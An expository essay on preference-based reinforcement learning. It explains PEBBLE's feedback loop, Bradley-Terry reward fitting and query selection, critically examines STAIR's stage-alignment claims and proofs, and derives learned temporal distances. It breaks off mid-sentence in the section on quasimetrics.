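# Unsupervised discovery of task stages for preference-based reinforcement learning

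## How does an agent learn from comparisons, and what is a task stage?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical case, a simulated robot arm at a table. The state is a list of 39 numbers, including the gripper's position, how far it is open and where the objects are. The action sets where the gripper moves next and how hard its fingers press. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, and the record of states and actions from one attempt is called a trajectory. A reward, one number for each state and action, measures how well the agent is doing. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of rewards along a trajectory,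 usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

Writing that reward is often the hard part. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) cites roboticists who installed accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to detect pouring, just to compute a reward. A written reward can also fail to capture what its author wanted. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated two-legged walker earned the maximum score while walking on one leg.

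Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the written reward with a teacher's choices. The teacher watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a reward to many such choices, and the agent trains on it. With 200 human choices, Lee and colleagues got the walker to use both legs. The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it with deep neural networks to Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons much easier to give consistently.

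### The loop

PEBBLE is the version of the method on which much later work builds, including STAIR, the stage-based method of Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*. Once training is under way it repeats six steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores every state and action in a buffer.
2. At intervals the program cuts segments from the stored trajectories, all of the same length, and puts them together in pairs. Each pair is a query.
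3. The teacher says which segment of each pair is better, or that they are equally good.
4. The program refits the reward model, a neural network that scores each state and action, to all the answers so far.
5. The program relabels the buffer: it replaces the old reward on every stored step with the new model's score.
6. The agent updates its policy on the relabelled experience and goes back to acting.

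The fifth step, relabelling, is PEBBLE's own contribution. Rewards change whenever the reward model changes, so Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which need a great deal of it. Reusing old experience greatly reduces that need, but the old steps carry scores from discarded reward models. Relabelling rescores them with the current model, which considerably improved performance on a task where a four-legged body learns to walk.

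An untrained agent moves mostly at random, so a teacher comparing two clips of its behaviour has little basis for choosing between them. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period without a teacher, in which the agent receives an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those already in its buffer. By the time the teacher receives the first queries, the clips show some variety of behaviour.

The teacher has to keep comparing clips as the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips had not covered. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

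### From choices to a reward

To fit rewards to choices the program needs a rule that connects them. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $R_1$ for the sum of the reward model's scores over segment $\sigma_1$, and $R_0$ for the sum over segment $\sigma_0$. The model gives the probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma_1$ as

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_0) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_0}}.$$

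If the sums are 3 and 2, the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. Only the gap between the sums matters, so 103 and 102 would give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

Fitting then means choosing the network's weights so that the teacher's actual answers come out as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all answered queries:

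$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_0) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose $\sigma_1$, 0 if the teacher chose $\sigma_0$, and one half for a tie. In the example, a teacher who picks the segment with the sum of 3 produces a loss of 0.31. A teacher who picks the other produces a loss of 1.31, and the correction to the network is correspondingly larger.

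Each answer depends only on the total reward of each clip, so a teacher who prefers one 50-step clip to another does not reveal which steps made the difference. The network has to infer that from many answers about different clips. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same formula and the same kind of limited query budget, notes that comparisons show which segment is better but not the scale of the reward, so a whole family of reward functions fits the same answers. This is mostly harmless for training a policy, since the agent only needs a reward that ranks behaviour correctly.

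### Which pairs to ask about

Human answers are scarce because people take time to give them. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, even though they gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Robot-arm tasks can need more. Luan and colleagues allow 2,000 answers for opening a window and between 1,000 and 20,000 for other tasks. At the contractors' pace, 20,000 answers would take about 17 to 28 hours. There are far more possible questions than a person could answer, since 10,000 stored segments make nearly 50 million pairs, so it matters a good deal which pairs the program sends to the teacher.

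A common way to choose pairs is by ensemble disagreement. The program trains several reward models, typically three, from different random starting weights. It draws a large batch of random pairs, computes each model's preference probability for every pair, and keeps the pairs on which those probabilities vary most. If three models give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a pair, the variance is about 0.11, and at least one model will have to change a lot whatever the teacher answers. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero, even though each model rates both options as equally likely to be preferred.

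An alternative scheme, entropy sampling, would pick that last pair because it selects pairs whose predictions are close to 50/50. Lee and colleagues used entropy sampling by default in the original PEBBLE and tested disagreement sampling as one of the alternatives. In their comparisons, Luan and colleagues run PEBBLE with disagreement sampling, which they say performs best.

How much it helps to choose pairs by model disagreement depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues, who introduced the method into this loop, called it a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks. In the PEBBLE experiments, both uncertainty-based schemes beat random choice on the four-legged walker, but they gave no advantage on simpler bodies and little on easy arm tasks such as closing a drawer. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found the same advantage on the four-legged walker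 in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods. When the teacher could declare ties, the uncertainty-based schemes drew more ties than the others, yet still led to higher returns. This suggests that ties are useful answers, at least when the models disagreed about the pair beforehand.

What disagreement measures is the state of the reward models. Whether a person could sensibly compare the two clips does not enter into it.

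### Scripted teachers and the test tasks

In most experiments the teacher is a program, called a scripted teacher, with access to the task's true reward. It sums this reward over each of the two segments and chooses the one with the larger sum. The agent sees only these answers. Scripted teachers make experiments fast and let researchers measure how much true reward the trained agent earns, which they could not do if the only standard were a person's judgment. Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted teachers on simulated robots and found that human answers were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones. Human answers did clearly better on one four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which it stood upright.

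Because a teacher who never errs is unrealistic, B-Pref also includes several flawed ones. One chooses its answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. Others declare ties when the clips' reward sums are close, or skip a query when both sums are low. The methods that Lee and colleagues tested in B-Pref often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers. But all these teachers respond only to amounts of reward and to chance. None of them is programmed to hesitate because one clip shows an arm reaching for something and the other shows it pulling. Experiments with scripted teachers can therefore measure how much a reward model gains from a given set of queries, but experiments with people are needed to measure how hard people would find them.

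Most of the evidence comes from three collections of simulated tasks. MetaWorld, by Yu and colleagues, has 50 tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a door or pushing a block to a target, and researchers usually report how often the arm succeeds. Its true rewards combine parts for reaching, grasping and placing an object, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the task is solved. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that two incompatible sets of rewards had been used under the same name, so comparisons between papers need some care. In the older set, the reward for picking up and placing an object peaks at around 1,200. A scripted teacher answers from whichever set the experimenter has installed, so the version could change its answers as well as the scores.

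The DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) provides simulated bodies that learn to walk or run. The true reward is mainly for forward speed, and in some tasks also for an upright posture. RoboDesk is a set of tasks for a robot arm at a desk. Luan and colleagues use one of these tasks, pushing a green button to switch on a light, and replace the original camera images with 68 numbers for the positions of the arm and the objects.

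### What a stage is

Many of these tasks divide naturally into parts, and a stage is a group of states that belong to one part. Luan and colleagues give the example of a robot that must travel to a distant object, grasp it and carry it to a target. Each part has its own criteria for doing well, such as a direct route when travelling and a precise grip when grasping. Opening a window has two parts, taking hold of the handle and pulling it. Running, by contrast, has no obvious parts, and Luan and colleagues treat the DMControl tasks as having a single stage.

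Their formal model consists of an ordered chain of stages, $\omega_1 \to \omega_2 \to \cdots \to \omega_N$, and a function $F(s,\omega)$ that gives the probability that state $s$ belongs to stage $\omega$. To divide a trajectory into stages, they assign each step to a stage so that the average of these probabilities is as high as possible. The trajectory must start in the first stage, and at each step it must either stay in its current stage or move to the next one.

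The condition can change which stage a step is assigned to. Suppose that at four successive steps the probability that a robot arm is still reaching for the window handle is 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, and that otherwise it is pulling. If each step were assigned to its more probable stage, the sequence would be reaching, pulling, reaching, pulling. The chain does not allow a return to an earlier stage, so the best cut puts the first three steps in the reaching stage and the last in the pulling stage. The average probability of the assigned stages is then 0.725. If the attempt fails before the arm gets hold of the handle, the trajectory covers fewer stages than the task has.

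This is a rather strict idealisation. If an arm loses its grip and has to reach for the handle again, it fits the chain only if we count it as still pulling or as never having started. Luan and colleagues also concede that stage definitions are subjective, since one person might treat fetching an object as a single stage while another would split it when the robot grasps the object. For this reason, Luan and colleagues don't ask anyone for a definition. STAIR uses temporal distance, a learned measure of how hard it is for the agent to get from one state to another, and never computes $F$ or settles on a number of stages.

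This is the sense in which the discovery of stages is unsupervised. Nobody names the stages, counts them or marks where one ends and the next begins. The teacher still labels preferences, and the reward model still depends entirely on those labels. (PEBBLE's opening period of exploration also goes by the name "unsupervised", but there the word refers to the absence of a teacher, and has nothing to do with stages.)

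The ordinary loop does not account for stages. Nabail and colleagues, writing in 2026, still sample segments uniformly from the whole trajectory, and reward models can disagree as much about two clips from different stages as about two from the same stage. A query about the window may therefore compare an arm moving toward the handle with an arm already pulling it. Luan and colleagues call this mismatch stage misalignment and blame it for much of the wasted feedback.

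## Why might comparing different stages waste feedback?

A query that pairs a reaching clip with a pulling clip may waste the teacher's time for two reasons. The teacher may find it hard to say which clip is better, because good reaching and good pulling have little in common. Even if the choice is easy, the answer may not help the agent, which needs to know how to reach while reaching and how to pull while pulling.

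Luan and colleagues claim both that questions comparing different stages are hard to answer and that the answers are less useful. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a question's difficulty doesn't determine its usefulness. Only the claim about usefulness can explain results with scripted teachers, because no question is hard for them.

### Are such comparisons hard for people?

Luan and colleagues support the claim about difficulty with event segmentation theory, an account from cognitive psychology of how people divide continuous experience into parts. As *Organisation of event files* summarises the theory, people use a working model of what is going on to predict what comes next. When the predictions become inaccurate enough, people experience a boundary between two events and update the model. Making tea can be one event or several smaller ones, such as opening a cupboard and filling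 the kettle, depending on what the observer is interested in. Luan and colleagues infer that comparing behaviours from different sides of a boundary increases the teacher's cognitive load and makes the answers more ambiguous.

The theory gives good reason to think that people see stages in a robot's behaviour, but it does not directly show that different stages are harder to compare. Perhaps the closest support for that inference comes from *Neural state changes during movie watching relate to episodic memory*, which notes that mental processing at a boundary, including the refreshing of working memory, demands attention. But this concerns someone watching one continuous stream move from one event to the next. A teacher who compares a reaching clip with a pulling clip watches two separate recordings, and neither has to contain a boundary. If boundaries caused the difficulty, clips in which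 the arm stops reaching and starts pulling would be the hard ones, and two such clips would be hard to compare even though their stages match. *How the brain segments experience* also cites evidence that people remember information better when it appears near a boundary, so boundaries are not simply a burden.

Psychologists still disagree about what makes people perceive a boundary between events. Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025), in *Prediction error is out of context*, dispute the dominant view that failed predictions are the main cause, and *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* treats the question as open. This disagreement matters little here, because Luan and colleagues' argument requires only that people segment what they see. Their argument lacks a measurement of how difficult cross-stage comparisons are. An experiment could check whether teachers take longer over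 cross-stage pairs, contradict themselves more often or decline to choose more often. In their human test, Luan and colleagues let labellers call two clips indistinguishable, but they do not compare how often labellers did so within stages and across them.

### What an answer teaches about the next action

To study how useful comparisons are, Luan and colleagues simplify the task to a chain of stages. Each stage is a single state in which the agent chooses one of several actions, all of which lead to the next stage. The teacher always answers according to the true reward, and each question compares two actions rather than two long clips. The learner keeps a separate score for every action in every stage, so nothing it learns about one stage, such as reaching, carries over to another, such as pulling.

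Suppose a task has a reaching stage followed by a pulling stage, with made-up rewards. In the reaching stage, a direct path earns 3 and a roundabout path earns 1. In the pulling stage, a steady pull earns 8 and a jerky pull earns 6. Every attempt passes through both stages, so the agent only has to decide which path to take and how to pull. It can learn both from two questions, one comparing the paths and one comparing the pulls. The other four possible questions compare a path with a pull, and the pull wins every time. Those answers are correct, but they don't help the agent choose between the two paths or between the two pulls.

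Luan and colleagues describe this by splitting the reward into the stage's average reward, which they call the stage reward bias, and the amount by which an action's reward is above or below that average. In the example, the stage averages are 2 and 7, and each action adds or subtracts 1. The stage reward bias represents a teacher's general preference for some stages over others, whatever the agent does within them. In the chain, the agent collects the stage averages whichever actions it takes, so they don't affect which policy is best.

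Whether the four cross-stage answers are "uninformative" depends on what the learner is supposed to find out. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on how robots should choose their queries, uses a common definition in which the best query is the one whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most, measured by mutual information. By that standard, the cross-stage questions are informative for a learner that doesn't yet know that pulling earns more than reaching, but the answers don't improve its policy.

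Cross-stage questions become the useful ones when the goal is different. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) deals with agents that must learn which kinds of behaviour a person cares about. There, a query is informative about one kind of behaviour when only one of the two clips shows it. The chain also leaves out the situation in which a cross-stage answer would most plausibly help. An arm in a real task can hover near the handle forever, but every action in the chain moves the agent towards pulling, so it never has to learn that pulling is worth reaching.

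### Counting the possible orderings

Luan and colleagues intend Proposition 2 to show that cross-stage questions waste feedback even without any stage reward bias. They compare a stage-aligned learner, which asks only about actions in the same stage, with a conventional learner, which asks about any two actions. For $N$ stages with $K$ actions each, they claim that the conventional learner needs on the order of $NK\log(NK)$ more questions in the worst case.

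The proof treats learning as ranking. There are $n!$ ways to order $n$ items, and one answer can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible, so finding the right one takes at least $\log_2 n!$ questions. The "worst case" is that the learner has to rank all the actions in a stage before it knows which is best. This is already pessimistic, because with reliable answers, four questions are enough to find the best of five actions, while ranking all five takes seven.

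The stage-aligned learner ranks $K$ actions in each of $N$ stages, which takes $N\log_2 K!$ questions. The conventional learner starts with $(NK)!$ possible orders of all the actions in all the stages. It does not need to find one particular order, because any order will do that ranks the actions within each stage correctly. Luan and colleagues take the number of acceptable orders to be $N!$, so that the conventional learner needs

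$$\log_2 (NK)! - \log_2 N!$$

questions. With 101 stages and five actions, the size they use in their simulation, this comes to about 3,280 questions, against about 700 for the stage-aligned learner.

But $N!$ is the wrong number. It counts the ways to arrange the stages as unbroken blocks, with all of one stage's actions above all of another's, and nothing in the problem requires blocks. In the window example, call the actions D (direct), R (roundabout), S (steady) and J (jerky). There are 24 orders of the four. Those that put D above R and S above J are:

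- D R S J
- S J D R
- D S R J
- D S J R
- S D R J
- S D J R

Only the first two keep each stage together, and $N! = 2$ counts only those. In general, the number of acceptable orders is $(NK)!/(K!)^N$, which gives 6 here. With this number in the formula, the conventional learner needs

$$\log_2 (NK)! - \log_2 \frac{(NK)!}{(K!)^N} = N \log_2 K!$$

questions, exactly as many as the stage-aligned learner. In the example, both need two. The published algebra also contains a separate slip, $e^N K!$ in place of $(K!)^N$, but correcting that alone would leave a large gap. The gap comes from the $N!$.

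A count of this kind can't produce a gap, because a learner that can ask about any pair can also ask only about pairs within a stage. If it chooses its questions as well as possible, it never needs more of them than a learner restricted to those pairs.

### Drawing questions at random

However, the conventional learner draws its questions at random instead of choosing the most useful ones, which gives Luan and colleagues a better argument. With 101 stages and five actions, there are 505 combinations of stage and action, which make 127,260 pairs. Only 1,010 pairs, or 1 in 126, lie within a stage. If only same-stage answers help, a learner that draws at random has to ask 126 questions on average to get one useful answer.

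*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows that choosing comparisons at random can be very inefficient. It considers objects at known points in a space, ranked by their distance from an unknown reference point. If an algorithm requests only the comparisons it can't infer from earlier answers, the average number it needs grows logarithmically with the number of objects, whereas random selection requires almost every pair. This advantage comes from skipping comparisons whose results can be inferred, though, and doesn't depend on dividing a task into stages.

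Proposition 3 uses the sampling argument to count the questions needed. Luan and colleagues assume that the stage reward bias is so large that, whenever two actions come from different stages, the stages alone decide which action the teacher prefers, as in the window example. Cross-stage answers then never help to rank the actions within a stage. Luan and colleagues round the share of useful questions to $1/N$ and multiply the stage-aligned total by $N$, which gives on the order of $N^2K\log K$ questions. For 101 stages and five actions, that is about 70,000 questions, compared with 700 when the questions are stage-aligned.

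The ratio between the two learners is about right under this assumption. Both totals are too low, because the figure of 700 assumes well-chosen questions within each stage, and more would be needed if they were chosen at random. Luan and colleagues concede that real stage reward bias is often smaller than the proposition requires, and they place the actual number of extra questions somewhere between Propositions 2 and 3. But the corrected count for Proposition 2 shows no extra questions, so the lower end of that range is unproven. With a small bias, cross-stage answers can also help indirectly: if D beats S and S beats R, then D beats R.

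The number of stages matters at least as much as the bias. Luan and colleagues describe opening a window as a two-stage task. If clips are split evenly between the stages, half of all random pairs already come from the same stage, so asking only about same-stage pairs reduces the feedback needed by at most half. The case for matching stages is stronger when a stage is short. If grasping takes up a tenth of the clips, only one random pair in a hundred compares grasping with grasping.

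In practice, choosing questions carefully sometimes makes little difference. In tests of *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, random sampling achieved most of the possible return, and choosing the pairs the model was most uncertain about added only a modest gain. Those tests did not involve stages, but they suggest that worst-case counts may exaggerate how much feedback random questions waste.

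Luan and colleagues also simulated the chain, with 101 stages (including the final state) and five actions in each. Each action has a random reward between 0 and 10, and each stage adds a random amount between 0 and a maximum called $R_{\text{bias}}$. The total reward is rescaled so that policies score between 0 and 101 whatever the bias. The reward model is a table of 505 scores, initially all zero. Each of 100 epochs uses 200 new questions to update the table with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For each question, the conventional learner draws two combinations of stage and action at random, while the stage-aligned learner draws one stage and then two actions within it.

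Luan and colleagues report that the stage-aligned learner learned more efficiently, which is unsurprising given the set-up. If the program draws actions independently, and so sometimes compares an action with itself, the stage-aligned learner gets about 160 same-stage comparisons between different actions in its first epoch, while the conventional learner gets about 158 in its whole run of 20,000 questions. The conventional learner therefore has to learn almost everything from cross-stage answers, and how much it can learn from them depends on $R_{\text{bias}}$. The stage amounts of two randomly chosen stages differ by more than 10 in a quarter of cases when $R_{\text{bias}}$ is 20, and in 81% of cases when it is 100. In those cases, no difference between actions can change the answer.

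Even that is far from Proposition 3's assumption, because keeping 101 stages more than 10 points apart would require rewards spread over more than 1,000 points. The simulation also gives the stage-aligned learner the true stages, which STAIR has to estimate. The simulation is good evidence that the sampling argument works in a long chain with a strong bias, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for a robot arm opening a window.

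### Do people prefer later stages?

Luan and colleagues ran a small test of whether real teachers have a stage reward bias. They trained expert policies on the true rewards of several MetaWorld tasks, including opening a window, and cut clips of 20 steps, about one second each, from the experts' trajectories. They then paired the clips at random and judged for themselves which clip in each pair did more to achieve the task's objective, giving 20 answers for each task. They tended to prefer the clip that started later in its trajectory.

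Twenty answers per task from people who know the hypothesis are weak evidence, and the instructions probably also biased the answers toward the hypothesis. The instructions for opening a window described the target behaviour as the window sliding to a clearly open position. A clip from late in the attempt shows that, but a clip of the arm approaching the handle does not. Labellers might have answered differently if the instructions had been about how smoothly or directly the arm moves.

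The experiment used clips of an expert, who both reaches and pulls well, so the clips differ mainly in how far the attempt has got. This makes a preference for later clips easy to detect, but the test can't show how strong that preference is compared with differences in skill. Proposition 3 requires a bias strong enough that the teacher would choose a clumsy pull over an excellent reach. The experiment did not include that comparison, which comes up all the time in training because many clips are clumsy.

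The labellers may also have been responding to progress rather than to stages. *SP3O* (2026), on learning from segment preferences without a reward model, cites earlier findings that people judge a clip partly by the situation at its end. Its formula for the teacher's choice therefore adds the estimated value of the final state and action to the sum of rewards in the clip. On that account, people prefer later clips because they end closer to the goal. The same would apply within a stage, so people would tend to prefer whichever of two reaching clips ends nearer the handle. Telling the two explanations apart would require pairs of clips from the same stage with different starting times. If people respond to progress, matching the stages would reduce the bias but not remove it.

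The result also fits poorly with the claim that cross-stage comparisons are hard. If people consistently prefer the later clip, they can answer easily by choosing it, and the stronger the stage reward bias, the easier the question becomes. Cross-stage pairs may be hard when one clip shows an excellent reach and the other a clumsy pull, and easy when both show an expert. But the experiment gives no direct evidence of difficulty, and its result fits better with comparisons that are easy to answer but provide little information about how to act.

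### Do the tasks have stages at all?

All of this assumes that the tasks divide into stages. Luan and colleagues tested that assumption with a neural network classifier that predicts, from a single state, the time step of the attempt at which it occurred. They trained expert policies to open a door, a drawer and a window, and collected a million steps for each task. The classifier was trained on half of the steps and tested on the other half, where its predictions were correct 81% of the time. They take this as support for the existence of stages, because states from different times must look very different for the classifier to do so well.

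Proposition 1 relates the classifier's accuracy to a measure of how well a task divides into stages. The measure is the average probability of the assigned stages under the best division, taken over expert trajectories, and a value of 1 means a perfect division. According to the proposition, the measure is at least the square of the classifier's accuracy, so an accuracy of 81% implies a value of at least 0.66. The proposition assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. For example, when it gives a step a probability of 70%, it must be right 70% of the time. Luan and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy but no check of its calibration.

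The bound holds under that condition, but its proof has little to do with stages in the ordinary sense. The proof cuts the attempt into blocks of equal length and calls each block a stage. With 100 steps and four stages, steps 1 to 25 form the first stage, whatever the arm is doing. The probability that a state belongs to a stage is the total probability that the classifier gives to the steps in that block, so a classifier that can identify the exact step can also identify the block. The same proof works for two stages or fifty, and a single stage containing every state would score 1 on any task, so high accuracy gives no reason to prefer one division over another.

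The measure does not reliably show whether a task has stages. An arm moving in a straight line at constant speed has no point where one stage ends and another begins. But each position occurs at exactly one time, so a classifier could identify every step, and the measure would be 1 for any number of stages. In a task with two obvious stages of 50 steps each, where the state doesn't change within a stage, the best classifier would always identify the stage but would identify the exact step only 2% of the time. Proposition 1 would then guarantee a value of only 0.0004.

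The classifier detects that the state changes steadily with time, so one can infer the time from the state. To show that a task has stages, one would want to find something that changes abruptly between them. The classifier's mistakes might help, because if stages are real, its wrong guesses should usually fall within the right stage. A task that consists only of moving the gripper to a point would be a useful control, since most people would say it has one stage and the classifier would probably still do well.

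## How can distance between states be learned from unlabelled trajectories?

STAIR uses temporal distance to judge whether two clips come from the same stage. The distance between two states is small if the agent can easily get from one to the other, and Luan and colleagues assume that such states belong to similar stages.

Distance in space, measured between two states' lists of numbers, is simpler to compute than a learned distance, but it doesn't reliably show whether the states belong to the same stage. Just before and just after the gripper closes on a window handle, the arm and the window are in the same places. Only the gripper's opening has changed a little, yet reaching has ended and pulling has begun. Two states from the reaching stage can be much further apart than that.

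In a spiral maze, two squares on either side of a wall are neighbours in space, but the walk between them may be long. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, compared three learned measures of distance on such a maze, using 100 random trajectories of 50 steps each. The first, from a network trained to predict the action between two successive states, did not increase smoothly along the spiral. The second, from a classifier that judged whether two states were within a set number of steps, worked for nearby squares but hardly distinguished the rest. Only the third, temporal distance, closely followed the length of the walk. The comparison rests on colour maps of a single maze, but the differences are easy to see.

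Temporal distance also depends on the policy, so two states can be close under one policy and far apart under another.

### From travel time to successor distance

The distance between two states could be measured by the number of steps the agent takes to get from one to the other, but this number varies between attempts. If the agent sometimes never arrives, the average is infinite, whether the agent fails once in a thousand attempts or nearly every time.

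The successor distance, which Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, introduced and STAIR adopts, avoids this by giving less weight to later arrivals. It starts from the discounted state occupancy. Imagine following the agent from state $x$ and stopping the clock at a random moment, with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The occupancy of $y$ is the probability that the agent is in $y$ when the clock stops:

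$$p_\gamma(y \mid x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, P(s_k = y \mid s_0 = x).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the probabilities are those of the agent's policy.

Occupancy alone makes a poor distance because it also depends on how long the agent stays in $y$. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that the agent always reaches $y$ after 10 steps. If it then remains there for good, the occupancy is 0.90. If it passes through once and never returns, the occupancy is 0.009, although the journey took just as long. The successor distance corrects for this by comparing the occupancy with that of an agent that starts in $y$:

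$$d(x,y) = \log \frac{p_\gamma(y \mid y)}{p_\gamma(y \mid x)}.$$

A more readable form follows from splitting the journey at the moment of arrival. Let $H$ be the number of steps the agent needs to reach $y$ for the first time. Before step $H$, nothing counts towards the occupancy of $y$. From step $H$ on, the agent behaves exactly like one that started in $y$, except that the discount has already shrunk everything by $\gamma^H$. Averaging over all possible journeys gives

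$$p_\gamma(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H}\big]\; p_\gamma(y \mid y),$$

and substituting this into the definition leaves

$$d(x,y) = -\log \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H}\big].$$

If the agent never arrives, $H$ is infinite and $\gamma^H$ is zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and natural logarithms, the formula gives:

| Journey from $x$ to $y$ | $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^H]$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| always 10 steps | 0.904 | 0.10 |
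| always 50 steps | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| 10 steps in half of the attempts, otherwise never | 0.452 | 0.79 |
| never | 0 | infinite |

If a journey between two states always takes the same number of steps, the distance is proportional to that number, at about 0.01 per step when the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. The distance also depends on the chance of arriving at all. Halving that chance always adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is equivalent to about 69 extra steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ but fewer than 7 at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 10-step journey with a 50% chance of arrival therefore has about the same distance as a certain journey of 79 steps. Luan and colleagues list a discount of 0.99 for training the policy but none for the distance, so it is unclear how many steps a lower chance of arrival is equivalent to in STAIR.

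### Does a large distance mean a new stage?

In the gripper example, suppose a half-trained arm grasps the handle within two steps in 5% of attempts and otherwise never does. The temporal distance from just before the grasp to just after it is then 3.02, whereas a reliable 40-step movement across the table has a distance of only 0.40. The states before and after the grasp are therefore far apart in temporal distance, even though they are close together in space.

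For an expert that always grasps the handle in two steps, the same distance is 0.02. The start and end of its reaching movement are now much further apart than the last moment of reaching and the first moment of pulling. If the expert never lets go of the handle, it can't return from pulling to reaching, so the distance in that direction is infinite. Temporal distance therefore reveals a boundary between stages when the agent often fails to cross it or can't go back, but not when the agent crosses it easily in both directions.

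States within one stage can also be far apart. Myers and colleagues give an example with four states, where the agent moves from state 1 to either state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and then to state 4. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance from state 1 to state 4 is only 0.02, but the distance from state 1 to state 2 is 0.70, because the agent visits state 2 only half the time. States 2 and 3 are infinitely far apart in both directions, since no trajectory includes both.

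A similar problem arises when a robot arm sometimes takes a direct path to the handle and sometimes a roundabout one. Both paths belong to the reaching stage, and a question comparing them teaches the agent how to reach. But an arm halfway along one path may never visit the middle of the other, so the exact distance between them could be very large. In practice, the learned distance may be smaller, because policies choose their actions partly at random, which makes more states reachable, and a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar states. How well the learned distance matches clips therefore depends partly on how the network generalizes to such pairs of states.

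### Training the network

Nobody has to calculate the occupancies directly. The program trains a network to match states with their futures, a technique called contrastive learning. Jiang and colleagues describe the version that STAIR reuses, which repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a batch of states $x_1, \dots, x_B$ at random from the stored trajectories.
2. For each $x_i$, it draws a random number of steps and takes the state that many steps later in the same trajectory as the partner, $y_i$. The draw follows the stopping clock described above, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the partner is about 100 steps ahead on average.
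3. It treats the partners of all the other states in the batch as wrong answers, or negatives, for $x_i$. These mostly come from other trajectories.
4. The network gives every combination of a state and a partner a score, $f(x_i, y_j)$.
5. The program adjusts the network's weights so that the true pairs score higher than the false ones.

No step involves a teacher or a reward. The quantity to minimise is the symmetrised InfoNCE loss:

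$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(x_i,y_j)}} + \log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(x_j,y_i)}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the true partner for a given starting state. With two candidates, it would be the Bradley-Terry formula from preference learning. With three candidates and scores of 2 for the true partner and 0 for each of the others, the probability is 0.79 and this part of the loss is 0.24. If the network gave all three the same score, this part of the loss would be 1.10.

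The second fraction covers the reverse task, identifying which starting state belongs to a given partner. "Symmetrised" refers to these two tasks and doesn't mean that the distance is the same in both directions. Both fractions are needed because adding a fixed amount to all the scores of one starting state would distort the distances without changing the first fraction. The second fraction rules out such shifts because they would change its value.

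A network that does both tasks as well as possible ends up with a particular score for each pair:

$$f^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_\gamma(y \mid x)}{C\, p_+(y)},$$

where $p_+(y)$ is how often $y$ occurs as a partner overall and $C$ is a constant. If $y$ follows $x$ five times as often as it occurs in general, the score is $\log 5$, or 1.6, apart from the constant. Intuitively, a candidate that is common everywhere gives little reason to match it with $x$ in particular.

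This score is not yet a distance because it depends on how common the target is. But the target is the same in $f^*(y,y)$ and $f^*(x,y)$, so subtracting one from the other cancels both $C$ and $p_+(y)$:

$$f^*(y,y) - f^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_\gamma(y \mid y)}{p_\gamma(y \mid x)} = d(x,y).$$

Myers and colleagues build this subtraction into the network by writing the score as $f(x,y) = c(y) - d(x,y)$. The term $c$ depends only on the target $y$ and accounts for how common it is, while $d$ depends on both states and is always zero when they are identical. After training, the program discards $c$ and uses $d$ as the distance.

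### What a quasimetric guarantees

An ordinary distance, or metric, is never negative and is zero only between a point and itself. It is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from $x$ to $z$ is at most the distance from $x$ to $w$ plus the distance from $w$ to $z$. A quasimetric has the same properties, except that it may differ between directions. Myers and colleagues compare climbing a mountain with sliding back down. Similarly, a policy that opens windows and never closes them can't return to its starting state.

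Myers and colleagues proved that the successor distance is a quasimetric even when the environment involves chance. For a single fixed policy, the triangle inequality follows quickly from the readable form. One way to reach $z$ from $x$ is to visit $w$ first and then continue to $z$, so the first arrival at $z$ can't be later than the end of that journey. Therefore

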